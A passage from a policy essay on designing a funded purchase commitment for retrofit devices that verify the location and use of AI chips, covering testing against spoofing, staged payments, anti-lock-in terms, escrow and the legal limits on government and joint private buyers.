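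The specification will need revising. The Belfer Center brief recommends that a consortium of companies and government agencies update the requirements each year, partly to stop an industry from capturing its regulator. But annual changes would be unfair to a supplier halfway through a two-year design. As a compromise, a supplier could register its design against a dated version of the specification, which would then apply to that design for 30 months. The buyer could change the requirements sooner only if someone demonstrated a working attack, and would pay for any redesign beyond what was needed to stop that attack.

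This wouldn't protect the supplier from better attackers. As AI tools make it cheaper to find flaws, a $2 million attack in 2029 may be much more powerful than one in 2027, even if the specification stays the same. The supplier will want a higher price for that risk.

### Passing the test without providing security

A device with an excellent enclosure and unbreakable keys can still prove very little if its connection to the chips is weak. Suppose an owner attaches the device to eight idle chips and sends the eight working chips to China. The device answers its location challenges on time, its seals are intact, and its log correctly records that the idle chips did nothing, so it passes every test of the device itself. *Technical Options* warns that retrofitted hardware may be easier to separate from an accelerator than built-in hardware.

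The remedy is to test the complete server. The attackers should win if they can move a chip, swap it for another or run hidden work on it without the device reporting a problem. The buyer also needs a register of which chips belong to which device, and should pay only for chips that keep sending valid reports.

A supplier could also cheat by sending the testers carefully made samples and then using a cheaper enclosure in production. The testers should therefore pick devices from the production line, and later from working data centers. If the supplier knowingly changed the design, it should have to repay the premiums and lose the rest of its order.

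An honest supplier's flawed design can also pass if the attackers overlook the flaw. Suppose half of all submitted designs have a serious flaw, and each of the three teams independently has a 50% chance of finding it. One flawed design in eight will pass, so about 11% of approved designs will be insecure. If each team's chance is only 30%, that share rises to about a quarter. Together, the teams will probably miss more flaws than this if they have similar training and try the same methods.

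The buyer should therefore hold back part of the price. It could pay 60% when the device starts working, 20% a year later and the final 20% after three years. If someone breaks the device, the buyer suspends any remaining payments, and the supplier loses them unless it repairs every device within 90 days. A supplier that repairs its devices in time should receive the full price even if it found the flaw itself, because otherwise it would have a reason to keep flaws secret.

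Holding money back makes the device more expensive. If the supplier thinks there is a 25% chance of losing the withheld 40%, it expects to receive 90% of the price and needs about $5,560 per device instead of $5,000. For 20,000 devices, the extra cost is about $11 million, which is reasonable for keeping the supplier interested in security after the sale. An unfixable flaw would still leave the buyer with useless devices, so the contract should also require the supplier to replace them or carry insurance.

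### Terms against lock-in

The contract should require a published interface between the device, the server and the buyer's verifier. Another company could then build a compatible device, and the buyer could check reports without using the supplier's service. Nvidia would also have to keep the relevant connections open in its servers, and a government could ask for this when it buys the servers.

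The firmware should be replaceable, including the algorithms that sign reports. *Technical Options* proposes that a device accept an update only if enough members of a named group approve it, and that different updates could need different approvals. The group might be the supplier, the funder, a representative of the data center owners and an independent laboratory. Any three could approve an ordinary update, but a change to what the device records would need the owners' consent. The device should also reject older versions, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with a known flaw.

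Reserving some orders for a second supplier also raises the buyer's cost. If the buyer reserves a quarter, the first supplier can count on only 15,000 devices and needs $6,333 for each, so the fund grows from $100 million to $127 million. At that price, the other 5,000 devices would give a second supplier a margin of about $27 million, enough to justify spending $13 million on development if its chance of passing is 50%. That development budget is much smaller than the first supplier's $40 million, so the reserve will probably work only if the published interface makes a compatible device cheaper to develop.

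Splitting the orders equally would give both suppliers enough to cover $40 million of development, but it would raise the price to $9,000 per device and the fund to $180 million. Reserving a quarter of the orders for a second supplier is a better compromise. If nobody else qualifies within two years, the first supplier could receive the reserved orders.

The Belfer Center brief also suggests protecting the buyer by capping the supplier's profit. A cap would be popular but could easily ruin the incentive. The basic commitment gives a successful retrofit maker $80 million after manufacturing costs, twice what it spent on development, because it had a 50% chance of losing that money. If the contract limited its profit to 20% of its development cost, it would receive $48 million and would take part only if its chance of success were at least 83%. Limiting the price of later devices and updates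 would protect the buyer with much less harm to the incentive.

### Making the promise credible

Each protection for the buyer adds to the price, and so does any doubt about whether the buyer will pay. The table adds the terms one at a time:

| Terms | Price per device | Fund for 20,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Basic break-even | $5,000 | $100 million |
| Also reserve a quarter of the orders | $6,333 | $127 million |
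| Also hold back 40% of the price | $7,037 | $141 million |
| Also allow for a two-year wait at 10% a year | $8,281 | $166 million |
| Also allow for a 25% risk that the buyer cancels | $10,672 | $213 million |

The risk of cancellation adds about $48 million, more than the device costs to develop. Valneva's experience shows that suppliers have reason to worry about cancellation. The funder can avoid most of this cost by putting $166 million in escrow, with written conditions for releasing it and an independent arbitrator for disputes. It should budget separately for testing, with $6 million for the first three teams and perhaps $2 million a year for new attacks.

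A foundation can put the money in escrow on the day it signs. A US agency would usually find this difficult, because the Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies to commit money that Congress hasn't yet appropriated. Civilian agencies can sign multi-year contracts for up to five years, but they must set aside either the full price or the first year's cost plus the estimated cost of ending the contract early. If the agency sets aside the smaller sum, the supplier can't be sure of the later orders, so the termination payment should at least cover what the supplier has spent on development.

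Congress can solve this by providing the money in advance. In 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, a programme to buy medicines and vaccines for use after biological, chemical or nuclear attacks. A chip commitment would need only a small fraction of that sum, but Congress would still have to pass a law.

Private buyers face competition law instead. If the five hyperscalers, with 71% of the world's AI computing power, agreed on which device to buy and how much to pay, a rejected supplier could accuse them of using their joint power to force down prices or shut it out of the market. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers joint purchasing unlikely to give buyers market power if their combined share is at most 15% of both the market they buy in and the market they sell in. Joint purchasing above that threshold isn't automatically illegal, but the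 companies would need a good justification and legal advice before they began.

The companies could reduce the risk by hiring an independent administrator. Each company would tell the administrator in confidence how much it wanted to spend, and none would see the others' plans for buying chips. The administrator would pay for any device that passed the published test, and every company would remain free to buy other devices on its own.
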